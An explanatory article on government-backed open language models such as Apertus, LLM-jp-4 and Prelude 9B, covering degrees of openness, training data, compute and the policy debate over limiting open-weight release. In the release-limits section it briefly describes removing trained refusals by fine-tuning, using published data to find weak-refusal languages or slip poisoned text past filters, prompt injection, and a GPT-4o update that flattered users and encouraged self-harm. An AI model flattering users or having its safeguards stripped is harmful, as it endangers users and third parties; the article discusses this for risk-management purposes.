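# Open language models from national research institutes: auditing, misuse and competition between countries

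## What national open language models are and who releases them

A national open language model is a large language model that a government has helped pay for and that its developers have put online for anyone to download. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and produce more text. Companies in the United States and China build the best-known ones, and several of those companies sell access without releasing the model itself. Since 2022, a growing number of universities, supercomputing centres and public research institutes in other countries have trained and published their own. Switzerland, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Portugal each have at least one, and the European Union co-finances another.

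The developers call all of these models open, but they release very different things. Some institutes publish only the finished model. Others also publish the texts they trained it on, the software they used and records of the training. How each part can be used depends on how a model is made.

### How a language model is trained

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of every possible next token. It does this using a fixed arrangement of multiplications and additions, called the architecture, and billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights start out random. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions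 of tokens, the weights encode a good deal of grammar and fact. They are stored as a large file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines or train it further to change what it does.

LLM-jp-4 is a pair of Japanese models from LLM-jp, a research consortium around Japan's National Institute of Informatics. The paper *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes their full training, which followed the usual stages. Pretraining took most of the effort. The developers first used 6.3 trillion tokens of Japanese, English, Chinese and Korean text and computer code, then 4.2 trillion more with a larger share of mathematics and code. In a middle stage, they used 0.8 trillion tokens to improve question answering and 0.4 trillion to lengthen the text that the models can take in at once, from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Finally, in post-training, they trained the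 models on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers to the same question.

Prelude 9B, the first official model of the EU-funded consortium OpenEuroLLM, has not gone through post-training, which turns a program that continues texts into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them. According to the launch announcement, OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the model has no conversational ability or refusal behaviour, and the consortium advises against using it as a chatbot without further work.

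Three other products of this process matter for openness. The training data are the documents left after the developers remove duplicates, spam and other unwanted text. The training code consists of the programs that clean the data and run the training, along with the settings for each stage. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training. Engineers need them to restart after a hardware failure, and the team behind the Swiss model Apertus saved one every 250 steps for that reason. Researchers can also use a series of checkpoints to find out when during training a model acquired a given ability or fault. OpenEuroLLM set the checkpoint interval for Prelude at 2,400 steps, or about 20 billion tokens.

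Developers give a model's size as its number of parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, a common design, the number of parameters active for each token also matters. Large parts of these networks consist of parallel blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them. The larger LLM-jp-4 model has 32.1 billion parameters, but each token uses 8 of 128 blocks at a time, so only 3.8 billion parameters are active for any one token. The smaller model is dense, meaning that every token uses all 8.6 billion parameters.

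### Degrees of openness

In the most recent classification, *Can Open Be Too Open?*, four computer scientists at ETH Zurich (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) classify models by whether their developers have published the weights, the data and the pipeline. They define the pipeline as the code for data processing, training, post-training, evaluation and serving, together with documentation. Some developers also include checkpoints, logs and settings, and there is no agreement on which of these a pipeline must contain to count as open. As of October 2026, the paper classified national models as follows.

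| Weights | Data | Pipeline | National examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Closed | HyperCLOVA X THINK (South Korea) |
| Open | Closed | Closed | Falcon-40B and Falcon-180B (UAE), BgGPT (Bulgaria) |
| Open | Open | Closed | SEA-LION v1 (Singapore) |
| Open | Closed | Open | ALIA (Spain) |
| Open | Open | Open | Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland), LLM-jp (Japan), Lucie-7B (France), Poro 34B (Finland) |

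They found no notable model whose developer had withheld the weights but published everything else. All models in the lower four rows are open-weight, and those in the bottom row are fully open.

A project can move between rows. SEA-LION, the Singaporean family, began with published data, but its third version has open weights only. Its developers built that version on models from Meta and Google, just as the Bulgarian team built BgGPT on Google's Gemma 2. An institute that continues training another developer's model cannot publish the original training data, because it never had it. Whether a model is trained from scratch, starting from random weights, or built on an existing base model therefore affects openness as well as independence.

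The models in the bottom row differ in how much of their training data is available. Zingg and colleagues count data as open if the developer has released a large portion of it, and they accept a list of web addresses in place of the documents if outsiders could largely rebuild the collection from it. Falcon's developers released too small a part of their pretraining data to qualify. Poro 34B qualifies, although some of its datasets are not publicly accessible or have since lost their licence.

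LLM-jp states explicitly which training data it does not release. The consortium sorts every dataset into one of five levels. It may redistribute data in the first level, use data in the second and third to train public models but not redistribute it, and use none of the data in the last two for public models. Liu and colleagues therefore trained LLM-jp-4 partly on texts that LLM-jp does not distribute. They require that third parties be able to obtain each dataset or construct an equivalent from public information, which they say is consistent with the Open Source AI Definition of the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Zingg and colleagues consider that definition's treatment of data too loose. The two groups agree on how to classify LLM-jp, but they would probably disagree about a model whose developers described their data well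 and released little of it.

Even complete training data can be partly opaque, because developers now use language models to write or select the text. LLM-jp refuses data made with OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama, because their terms of use could restrict what happens to the result. FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of educational web pages, relies on a filter built with a Llama model, so LLM-jp rebuilt the filter. It used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, whose licence it accepts, to grade 450,000 documents, then trained a small classifier on those grades to score all 24.5 billion documents in the parent collection. Qwen3's own training data are unpublished, so anyone tracing why a page entered the Japanese corpus cannot inspect the grading model as they can the corpus.

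In *Apertus 1.5*, the Swiss developers Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) call for open values alongside open weights, data, code and recipes. They have published a charter of the principles they used in post-training. They also require users to accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the model.

### The main releases

Publicly backed models of this kind go back to BLOOM, which the research collaboration BigScience published in 2022. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, named BigScience as one of a handful of organisations that had released more than model weights. Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released the Falcon models in 2023. A table of national models in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, lists them as trained from scratch and open, but does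 not indicate how much of the data was public.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS, Switzerland | September 2025 | 8B and 70B | 15T | Weights, checkpoints, scripts that rebuild the data, training code, evaluation tools |
| Apertus 1.5 | The same | By July 2026 | 8B and 70B | A further 4T (8B) and 2T (70B) | As before, plus the weights after each stage of post-training and the post-training data |
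| LLM-jp-4 | LLM-jp, Japan | Paper of October 2026 | 8.6B; 32.1B (3.8B active) | 11.7T | Weights, code, and the data that LLM-jp may redistribute |
| Amália | Consortium of universities and research institutions, Portugal | July 2026 | – | – | Weights, training dataset, source code |
| K2 Horizon | Institute of Foundation Models, UAE | September 2026 | Six models, 0.9B to 375B | – | Announced with weights, data, code and checkpoints; see below for the largest |
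| Prelude 9B | OpenEuroLLM, EU | December 2026 | 9.1B | About 10T | Weights, checkpoints, code, logs, and data for all but the last phase |

(B stands for billion, T for trillion.)

Apertus has the longest record of these models. Two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, lead the project with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre in Lugano. CSCS contributed more than 10 million hours of processor time on its Alps machine, according to EPFL's *Apertus*, and the public board that oversees the two universities also provided funding. Version 1.5 builds on the first models with further training and also accepts images and sound as input. In EPFL's release notice, *Apertus 1.5*, the partners promise regular updates over the coming years.

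Two entries in the last column need qualifying. One is K2 Horizon, a family of models from an institute at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI (2026) announced on 3 September that every model in the family was fully open, with weights, code, training data and methodology. *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, repeated the description and added intermediate checkpoints. But the institute's own description of the largest model on the download site Hugging Face, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, says that the final weights are out and that the data, the code and the earlier checkpoints "will be released". Until they are, that model is open-weight but not fully open.

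Prelude's published training data has a narrower gap. *Prelude 9B* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported the day after the release that OpenEuroLLM was still preparing the data from the final training phase. That phase covered about 2 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens, according to IlSoftware.it's *L'Europa pubblica Prelude 9B*, so about a fifth of the training data was missing at launch. Developers commonly save their best data for the end of training, so this fifth matters more to an auditor than its size suggests.

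Portugal's Amália has the smallest known budget in the table. A consortium of universities built it with €5.5 million from EU recovery funds, according to The News International's *Portugal debuts first open-source AI model as Europe pushes for tech sovereignty*. Public bodies, companies and researchers are meant to build on it, and the government does not offer it to the public as a chatbot. Its first uses include a museum guide, a lesson-planning assistant for teachers and decision support for the navy.

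### Institutes and companies

Some governments pay companies to build the national model. South Korea's science ministry runs a Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, in which firms train models from scratch with public support. The telecommunications company SK Telecom led the consortium that built one of them, A.X K1. LG and the start-up Upstage have built others. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists A.X K1 with 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, and about 10 trillion training tokens. SK Telecom obtained the processors itself and released the weights under a licence that allows commercial use.

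The European Union supports both kinds of developer. It co-funds OpenEuroLLM, and in June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an openly available model with more than 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*).

The type of developer does not determine how open a model will be. The public institute that released Falcon withheld most of its data, while Zingg and colleagues class models from Apple and Nvidia as fully open, although Nvidia left some data unreleased. Developers do differ in their reasons for publishing. A university benefits from other people's research on its model and has no product to protect. A company in a state programme may have to publish weights as a condition of support but may still want to keep its data private as a commercial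 asset.

### How many there are

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) is the broadest count of such efforts. It covers sovereign AI projects, meaning government-backed attempts to reduce dependence on foreign AI, and deliberately excludes the United States and China. To qualify, a project must have a documented government commitment of money or resources, a stated national interest, and an actual investment in computing, models or data. For models with known budgets, the index's note on methods sets a minimum of $250,000 in public money, which is low enough to include small countries and small adaptations of foreign models. The index starts in December 2022, so it excludes BLOOM, which was released earlier.

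CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 sovereign AI projects across 67 countries and the European Union as of June 2026, up from one in January 2023. Only 32 percent concern models, while 59 percent concern infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers, and 9 percent concern data.

CNAS counts 21 models trained from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Its August commentary says these make up "about 40 percent" of all model projects, which would imply a total of only 52 or 53. The total in its index is approximately 63, so a third is the safer figure for the share of all known model projects. CNAS does not state the denominator it used for the 40 percent. It may have excluded projects whose developers do not disclose how they built the model, since only 25 of the 63 name a base model, usually an American one.

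An earlier snapshot of the index is consistent with this. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026), Pablo Chavez, one of the three people who compile the index, counted 50 language model projects in it as of January 2026. Seventeen had trained from scratch, 19 had used an existing base, 4 had done both, and 10 had not disclosed their approach. The share that trained from scratch is 34 percent, or 42 percent if the four mixed projects are included.

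Most of the 50 national projects Chavez counted have published their weights. He classed 43 of them (86 percent) as open in some form, but 6 of those had only announced a release. By January 2026, 37 projects (74 percent) had released weights, 26 under permissive licences and 11 with restrictions such as a ban on commercial use. Three projects, in Brazil, Oman and Vietnam, were closed, and the status of four was unclear. Chavez's count does not cover training data. Zingg and colleagues name only four fully open models that developers built for national independence, though their list is not meant to be complete.

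### How much computing they took

The usual measure of the effort behind a model is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training consumed. For models of this type a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per weight for each token. Making the prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count.

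For the larger Apertus 1.0 model, the formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its developers' more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7 percent higher. The formula leaves out some of the computation, notably comparing each token with the ones before it, so a gap of that size is not a concern. The same calculation for the other models whose size and token count are public gives the following results.

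| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B, including version 1.0 | 70B | 17T | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 70B | 15T | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| A.X K1 | 33B | 10T | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| LLM-jp-4 8.6B | 8.6B | 11.7T | 6.0 × 10²³ |
| Prelude 9B | 9.1B | 10T | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| LLM-jp-4 32.1B | 3.8B | 11.7T | 2.7 × 10²³ |

Rounding changes the smaller entries slightly. Using 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens gives 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP for LLM-jp-4, and using exactly 9 billion parameters gives 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP for Prelude. Judging training compute by a model's total parameter count can introduce a much larger error. A.X K1 has seven times as many parameters as the 70-billion-parameter Swiss model Apertus but took less than a third of the compute to train. The largest K2 Horizon model activates 26.67 billion parameters for each token, according to vLLM's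 usage guide, *K2 Horizon 375B*. Training it therefore took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion tokens, less than half of what Apertus required.

Apertus stands out in this group because its training used eleven or twelve times as much compute as Prelude's. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the training run for the 70-billion-parameter model would take 90 days on 4,096 of the Alps supercomputer's processors and use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Few public institutes have a machine on which they could reserve that much time. The EU's AI Act also ties some of a developer's duties to the amount of compute used in training.

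CNAS judges that every national model trained from scratch is far less capable than frontier models, and reports that about two-thirds of these national models have fewer than 70 billion parameters. It compares them with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which has 2.8 trillion. That is forty times as many as the larger Apertus model, though the ratio of training compute may be quite different, since it depends on how many of those parameters are active and how much text Moonshot used. Imanol Schlag, who leads the Swiss project with two colleagues, told EPFL that Apertus is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models and that the aim is a transparent model organisations can build on with confidence.

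## The case for releasing everything: weights, data and training code

Supporters of full release argue that a public institute owes the public an account of what it built, because it trains its model with taxpayers' money, on a state-funded supercomputer, and mostly on text that other people wrote. In the technical report on Apertus that EPFL and its partners published in September 2025, Hernández-Cano and colleagues make the point more modestly, writing that a culture of openness suits the public basis of the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind the model. When CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 in July, it named accountability among the project's aims.

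Releasing the weights, data and training code matters more once public offices depend on a model. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider. A resident who disputes a translation has good reason to ask how the model produced it. Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs Apertus in its own newsroom, and its editor Samuel Hufschmid told CSCS that "we know what we're building on".

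The rest of the argument has to show that weights alone do not give such an account, that data and training code do, and that an institute can publish both without ending up with a much worse model.

### What the weights leave out

Liu and colleagues at the Japanese consortium LLM-jp argue that the choice of data, the way developers process it, the training objective and the optimisation method all affect how a model behaves. The weights are only the end result, so they are "insufficient for fully understanding" where an ability or a bias came from. When a few companies withhold the data and training details, outside researchers have little to work with to explain a model's risks.

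A model can score well on a test from memory if the questions were in its training data, and outsiders can't search that data when only the weights are published. Before post-training, the Apertus developers searched their example questions for runs of eight tokens shared with the tests they planned to use, then removed any example that overlapped with more than half of a test question. They found hundreds of test problems in translation, including a fraction-simplification problem that appeared in English in the training data and in Urdu in the test.

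Published data also let other teams make fair comparisons. The Swiss team tested whether its design learned faster than that of OLMo 2, a fully open model family from the American non-profit Ai2. Because Ai2 had released its data and the code that loads them, the team could train its design on exactly the text used in OLMo 2's first 20,000 training steps. The Swiss design reached about the same error with 46 percent fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters and 30 percent fewer at 7 billion.

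The published record includes problems in training. The larger Apertus model did not improve as expected near the end of pretraining, when the software shrinks each adjustment to the weights. The developers suspect they had set the adjustments too small from the start, and say a tight schedule kept them from trying other values. While training the smaller model, they switched to a less precise number format that raised speed by about 26 percent, but they switched back after 300 billion tokens because the error had jumped. Another team can test the suspected cause of the first problem on the published checkpoints and avoid the second. Repeating the whole run as a check is far harder because it needs thousands of processors for three months.

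### Whose text went in

Website owners can post a file called robots.txt that tells automated crawlers which pages they may copy. Developers who respect these files usually apply them as they stood on the day of the crawl. If an owner blocked AI crawlers in 2024, these developers could therefore still train on copies of the site from earlier years. For Apertus, the developers applied later blocks to the earlier copies as well.

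The developers ranked web domains by how much text each had contributed to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large collections of English and multilingual web pages, and took the top million from each. For every domain that still responded, they fetched the robots.txt file as of January 2025. If the file blocked all crawlers, or the AI crawlers of any one of eleven organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, they deleted the site's text from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.

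This removed an estimated 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the multilingual ones. FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of the English collection, shrank from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion. In the developers' tally of deleted English documents, 82 percent came from sites that blocked OpenAI's crawler. The tally is probably a sample, since it covers fewer than 7 billion characters, far too few to account for all the deleted text.

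The rule still favours the developer in some cases. If a site had no robots.txt file or had gone offline, the team treated its text as free to use. The team did not check domains outside the two lists. Only a site's operator controls its robots.txt file, so an author who blocks crawlers on their own site cannot block them from copies of the same article elsewhere.

The removal of personal data was narrower. Software searched for email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced each with a neutral marker. The developers do not list names and home addresses, which follow no fixed pattern, among the data they removed. They did not apply the search to mathematics and code because it produced too many false positives there. In nine of the 1,811 languages in the training data, a separate filter removed the 5 percent of documents that scored highest for toxicity.

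Hernández-Cano and colleagues give a reason to remove dangerous or private material from the data before training, and it applies to any open-weight model. Anyone who has the weights can undo trained refusals with more training, so refusals cannot reliably keep such material out of reach. The material is harder to extract if the model never saw it.

### The Goldfish objective

Some of the text that remained was still under copyright, and language models can memorise passages that they meet often. To limit this, the Swiss team changed the quantity that training tries to reduce, known as the loss. Ordinary training averages the model's error over every token. The Goldfish objective, which other researchers proposed in 2024, leaves some tokens out:

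L(θ) = −(1/|G|) × Σᵢ Gᵢ × log P_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

θ stands for the weights, xᵢ is the token at position i, and P_θ is the probability the model gives that token after reading the ones before it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts in training and 0 if it is masked, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still reads masked tokens when predicting later ones, but training never corrects its predictions at the masked positions. If it later generates the same passage, it is therefore more likely to get those tokens wrong, and a wrong token tends to make the rest of the text diverge from the original.

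To decide whether to mask a token, the developers' software computes a number from a window of 50 tokens, looks it up in a fixed table of random values, and masks the token if the value is below 1/50. Identical passages therefore lose the same tokens every time. If the software made a new random choice each time, every token in a passage that appears a hundred times would eventually go unmasked. The 1/50 threshold masks 2 percent of tokens, or about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion.

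At a rate of 2 percent, a 500-token passage, roughly a page of a book, loses ten tokens on average. The chance that it loses none is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, about 1 in 24,000. For a 50-token passage, the chance is 36 percent. The method should therefore protect a page of a novel much better than it protects a couple of sentences.

To measure recall, the team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, an archive of out-of-copyright books, in the training data between 1 and 128 times each. After training, they gave the models the beginning of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models produced with the original. Their main score, Rouge-L, is the share of the original that the output reproduces in the same order, with gaps allowed, so even unrelated texts score above zero.

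| 70B model, 500 tokens of context | Never seen | Seen 128 times |
|---|---|---|
| Rouge-L, some randomness in word choice | 0.175 | 0.180 |
| Rouge-L, always the likeliest word | 0.178 | 0.188 |
| Longest identical run, some randomness | about 5 tokens | about 6 tokens |

The first row, where the model chose words with some randomness, is the better evidence. Its output there was nearly as varied as the original passages, and recall stayed at the level for unseen text. When the model always picks the most likely word, it tends to fall into loops, and looping text scores low whether or not the model has memorized the passage.

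The method failed on famous texts. Of 10,672 planted passages, the models reproduced 22 with a score of 0.7 or more, and all 22 came from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. Many copies of these works are online, with different line breaks and spacing. One changed token alters the number that the software computes, so a token masked in one copy is visible in the next. The method would presumably also fail on copyrighted song lyrics or news stories that many sites repost with small changes.

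The team found little loss of quality from the Goldfish objective. It trained pairs of models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, using the objective for one model in each pair. The models in each pair had similar test results, and the 8-billion Goldfish model was slightly better on most tests. But these runs were less than a hundredth as long as the final one, and all six models scored about the same as guessing on MMLU, a broad four-choice knowledge test.

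### Principles for the model's conduct

Post-training also determines how a model talks about religion, politics and other contested subjects. Most developers leave this to general preference data. The Swiss team instead wrote a charter of eleven articles, drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus and respect for several languages, and printed the full text in its report. The tenth article, for example, requires that humans keep ultimate control and that the system not express interests of its own, including self-preservation.

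The developers then asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each of the eleven articles, and counted only the roughly 88 percent who passed an attention check. Among those with an opinion, agreement averaged 97 percent and was lowest, at 93 percent, for the article against giving licensed professional advice. Most of the articles would be hard to disagree with, and respondents could rate the draft but not add to it. They ranked sound reasoning and verified facts as most important, and collective decision-making among the less important. The Swiss AI Initiative plans to let other institutions and the public help revise the text.

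To apply the charter, the team classified 72,698 of about 453,000 prompts as controversial and the rest as ordinary. It collected answers to each controversial prompt from several models, then gave Alibaba's Qwen3-32B the full charter and had it score every answer from 1 to 9. For ordinary prompts, a scoring model built on Meta's Llama rated the answers. The team then trained Apertus further to favor answers that scored well.

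Readers can find out which principles shaped the answers and that a Chinese company's model scored how well each answer fitted them. Qwen and Llama models, whose developers have not published their training data, generated many of the answers. Supporters of full release accept such models because they have no fully open substitutes of the same quality, and because the published record at least names the models used.

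### The price in performance

If openness made models much worse, few people would use them and the other benefits would shrink. The Swiss team tested part of this by fine-tuning an unfinished 8-billion-parameter Apertus model twice on Tulu 3, a public collection of example answers. One run used every example that did not overlap with the tests, and the other also left out examples whose licences broke the team's rules.

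| Test, percent correct | All licences | Permissive licences only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge in English | 53.8 | 39.1 |
| Global-MMLU, the same in 15 languages | 52.9 | 50.0 |
| SwitzerlandQA, Swiss regional knowledge | 59.0 | 57.9 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 47.9 | 50.1 |
| HumanEval, programming (ten tries) | 35.3 | 38.4 |

Only the English MMLU score fell far. The multilingual version barely changed, so the missing examples had probably taught the model more about how to set out an answer than about facts. The English score recovered to 60.9 in the finished 8-billion-parameter model, which the team trained on a larger mixture that met the same licence rules.

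The results for the finished 70-billion-parameter model are less encouraging. These are its average scores after post-training, beside those of two open-weight models of its size and the largest OLMo 2 model.

| Group of tests | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 63.4 | 68.4 | 68.8 | 68.0 |
| Cultural knowledge | 61.5 | 69.6 | 66.8 | 58.1 |
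| Reasoning and instructions | 61.8 | 83.8 | 79.4 | 75.1 |
| Coding and mathematics | 54.4 | 74.3 | 74.6 | 56.7 |

Apertus trails the open-weight models by 5 to 8 points on knowledge and culture and by about 20 on coding and mathematics. It did better than Llama 3.3 at translating to and from Romansh, a Swiss national language with about 60,000 speakers. These open-weight models all date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones are further ahead.

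OLMo 2 is also fully open, has less than half as many parameters, and beats Apertus in three of the four groups, so publishing everything does not explain the gap. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models had an extra stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which Apertus 1.0 did not. The suspected mistake in the size of the adjustments may also have held the larger model back. The team had no unfiltered 70-billion-parameter model for comparison, so it is unknown how much the opt-outs and licence rules reduced performance at full scale. CSCS says that version 1.5 reasons better and follows instructions more reliably.

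Liu and colleagues report that LLM-jp-4 performs about as well on Japanese tests as strong open-weight models of similar size. Together, these results suggest that a public institute can release everything and still match companies' models of the same size in its own languages, though neither project has shown this for the hardest mathematics and programming.

### Other release choices

LLM-jp agrees with the Swiss team about publishing the process, but it sets different legal limits. Its strictest rule bans text produced with the help of GPT, Claude or Llama models. Meta's licence, for instance, can require a particular name for the resulting model and a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The consortium also checks how outside datasets were made, and rejects even a permissively licensed one if a barred model was used to make it.

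As a result, the two projects treated the same dataset differently. Apertus trained on FineWeb-Edu with its original Llama-based filter, and later on a second English collection that the same filter had selected. LLM-jp replaced that filter with its own, which took about a day and a half to run on 128 processors, a short time compared with months of training. The Japanese rule makes it easier for companies to build on the model, because fewer outside terms can apply to what they build.

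The projects also set different terms for users. Both release their models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use, but the Swiss developers add an acceptable-use policy for version 1.5. LLM-jp decided against any restriction on use. Liu and colleagues argue that people who mean harm will ignore the terms, while careful users will spend time working out whether a vague ban covers them and may give up on useful work. They distinguish legal permission from users' ethical duties, which they say include checking the output and respecting other people's rights.

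The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi released its largest K2 Horizon model before the training data, and OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B before the last part of its data. Until the remaining data is published, outsiders cannot fully check either model's data for opt-outs, licences or personal information, as they can with Apertus. Staged releases are understandable, since cleaning up trillions of tokens for publication takes work, but users may build on a model long before anyone can examine what went into it.

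### Less data and more legal risk

An institute that publishes its training data has less text to choose from. Good proprietary text improves a model, but its owners rarely let a developer republish it. Zingg and colleagues add that publishing some material, such as answers written by paid annotators, raises ethical problems. The Swiss team looked through many sources on Swiss law, politics and culture and found only four that met its standards for availability and licensing. These held about 6.8 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of the amount the model was trained on, and the team left them out of pretraining to keep the base model neutral.

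Publishing the training data also makes a developer easier to sue. An author who suspects that a company trained a closed-data model on her book first has to prove it, whereas she can search an open dataset for the title. Zingg and colleagues expect this to raise the risk of liability, although the legal basis is still unclear. They also note that a model used by a government will attract more scrutiny than most. Filters miss some material, and nobody knows whether a court would accept the Goldfish objective as sufficient protection. Users share some of the risk, because they could lose access to the model or face claims themselves.

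This puts honest developers at a disadvantage. If two institutes trained on the same disputed text, the one that published its data would be more likely to be sued. Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already reduced the supply of open training data. The Apertus team responded to the risk with its filters and a legal assessment under Swiss law by David Rosenthal and Livio Veraldi, two of the project's advisers. The team says it designed the release to comply with the data provisions of the EU's AI Act. Other developers publish most of their data and withhold the rest, which lets them train on text they have no right to distribute.

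## The case for limits on release

Most supporters of limits agree that open models are useful. They object to publishing weights before anyone has shown that the model is safe, because nobody can undo the release. Few want a ban. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting one, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied it. According to the blog post *Responsibility follows control*, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

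The two sides also agree on the basic facts. In an industry letter defending open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', while supporters of limits conclude that the developer has to do the safety work before release.

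### What a developer gives up

The argument for limiting release rests on four claims. Once weights are published, nobody can withdraw them. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's trained refusals. The developer can't reliably fix copies that people have already downloaded. And a flaw often harms people other than those running the model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first claim with two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model it runs on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Taking the file down would make the model harder to find, but people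 who already have a copy could go on using and sharing it.

For the models it hosts, OpenAI can also check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. An institute that publishes weights can do none of this and will struggle even to find out what people use the model for.

Trained refusals are a weak substitute for limits on release because they are easy to remove, and Casper and colleagues think developers can at best make the removal laborious. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel add in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change.

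Zingg and colleagues argue that flaws are harder to repair in language models than in ordinary software. A programmer can usually close a security hole by changing a few lines of code, and app stores and automatic updaters then deliver the fix. A model has no equivalent lines to change. Its developers can train it further or try to remove something it has learned, but these methods are unreliable and sometimes only make the flaw harder to detect. To be certain the flaw is gone, they would have to retrain the model from scratch, which would take about three months for the larger Apertus model. Even then, the new model could produce other unsafe answers, because it generates new text every time.

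Getting a repaired model to users is also difficult. Many people run open-weight models offline and may never hear of an update. Others have fine-tuned their copy, and the new weights may not work with their changes. The Swiss partners promise regular updates to Apertus, but each user has to choose to install them.

Software users usually install security updates because a security hole puts them or their customers at risk. Each user who installs the fix leaves attackers with one fewer target, and the maker can display warnings or stop the program from running until the user updates it. Zingg and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails when someone uses a model to learn how to make a biological weapon. The victims never used the model, and the attacker has every reason to keep the flawed version. Other users who update protect nobody, because the attacker has a separate copy. The comparison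 with software holds better for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions on a web page to hijack another person's AI assistant. The user is the victim in that case and wants the fix.

Zingg and colleagues conclude that a developer must test a model before release and assume that an adversary will tamper with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that a worst-case assessment must cover malicious fine-tuning.

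Özcan and colleagues argue that fully open models, which are published with their data and code as well as their weights, are easier to retrain for harmful ends. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that attackers can use the data to find languages in which a model's refusals are weak, and can study a published data filter to get poisoned text past it. Nobody has established how much each component adds to the danger in practice, and Özcan and colleagues ask research funders to support work on this. The weights matter most, so the case for withholding data and code is weaker than the case for withholding weights.

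### Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety

The most developed proposal comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the Brussels think tank where Özcan and colleagues work. Its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* recommends tiered release standards. Developers could publish models below certain risk levels with few restrictions. For more advanced models, they would need progressively stronger evidence that the risks are under control.

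Özcan and colleagues expect most models to stay open to everyone. Only researchers with verified credentials could download frontier models that exceed the safety thresholds but still have clear scientific value. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already work this way. Other researchers could use such a model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can run experiments without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues write that a model that cannot be released safely "must not be released at all."

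CFG wants AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to lead work on thresholds. It suggests building on the safety cases that the UK's institute uses. In a safety case, a developer makes a precise claim, presents evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim. For an open-weight model, the claim might be that a person without training in biology gets no significant help towards a weapon, even from a copy that an expert has tampered with. CFG would also give specialists a permanent role, similar to that of the scientific board that advises the international chemical weapons watchdog on new technology.

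A developer can produce some of this evidence through staged release, which Casper and colleagues recommend. The developer first gives limited access to the model, watches for unexpected uses, and can still add safeguards or change its plans before publishing the weights. This takes time and requires someone to run the service, which is an extra burden for projects such as Portugal's Amália that have no public chatbot.

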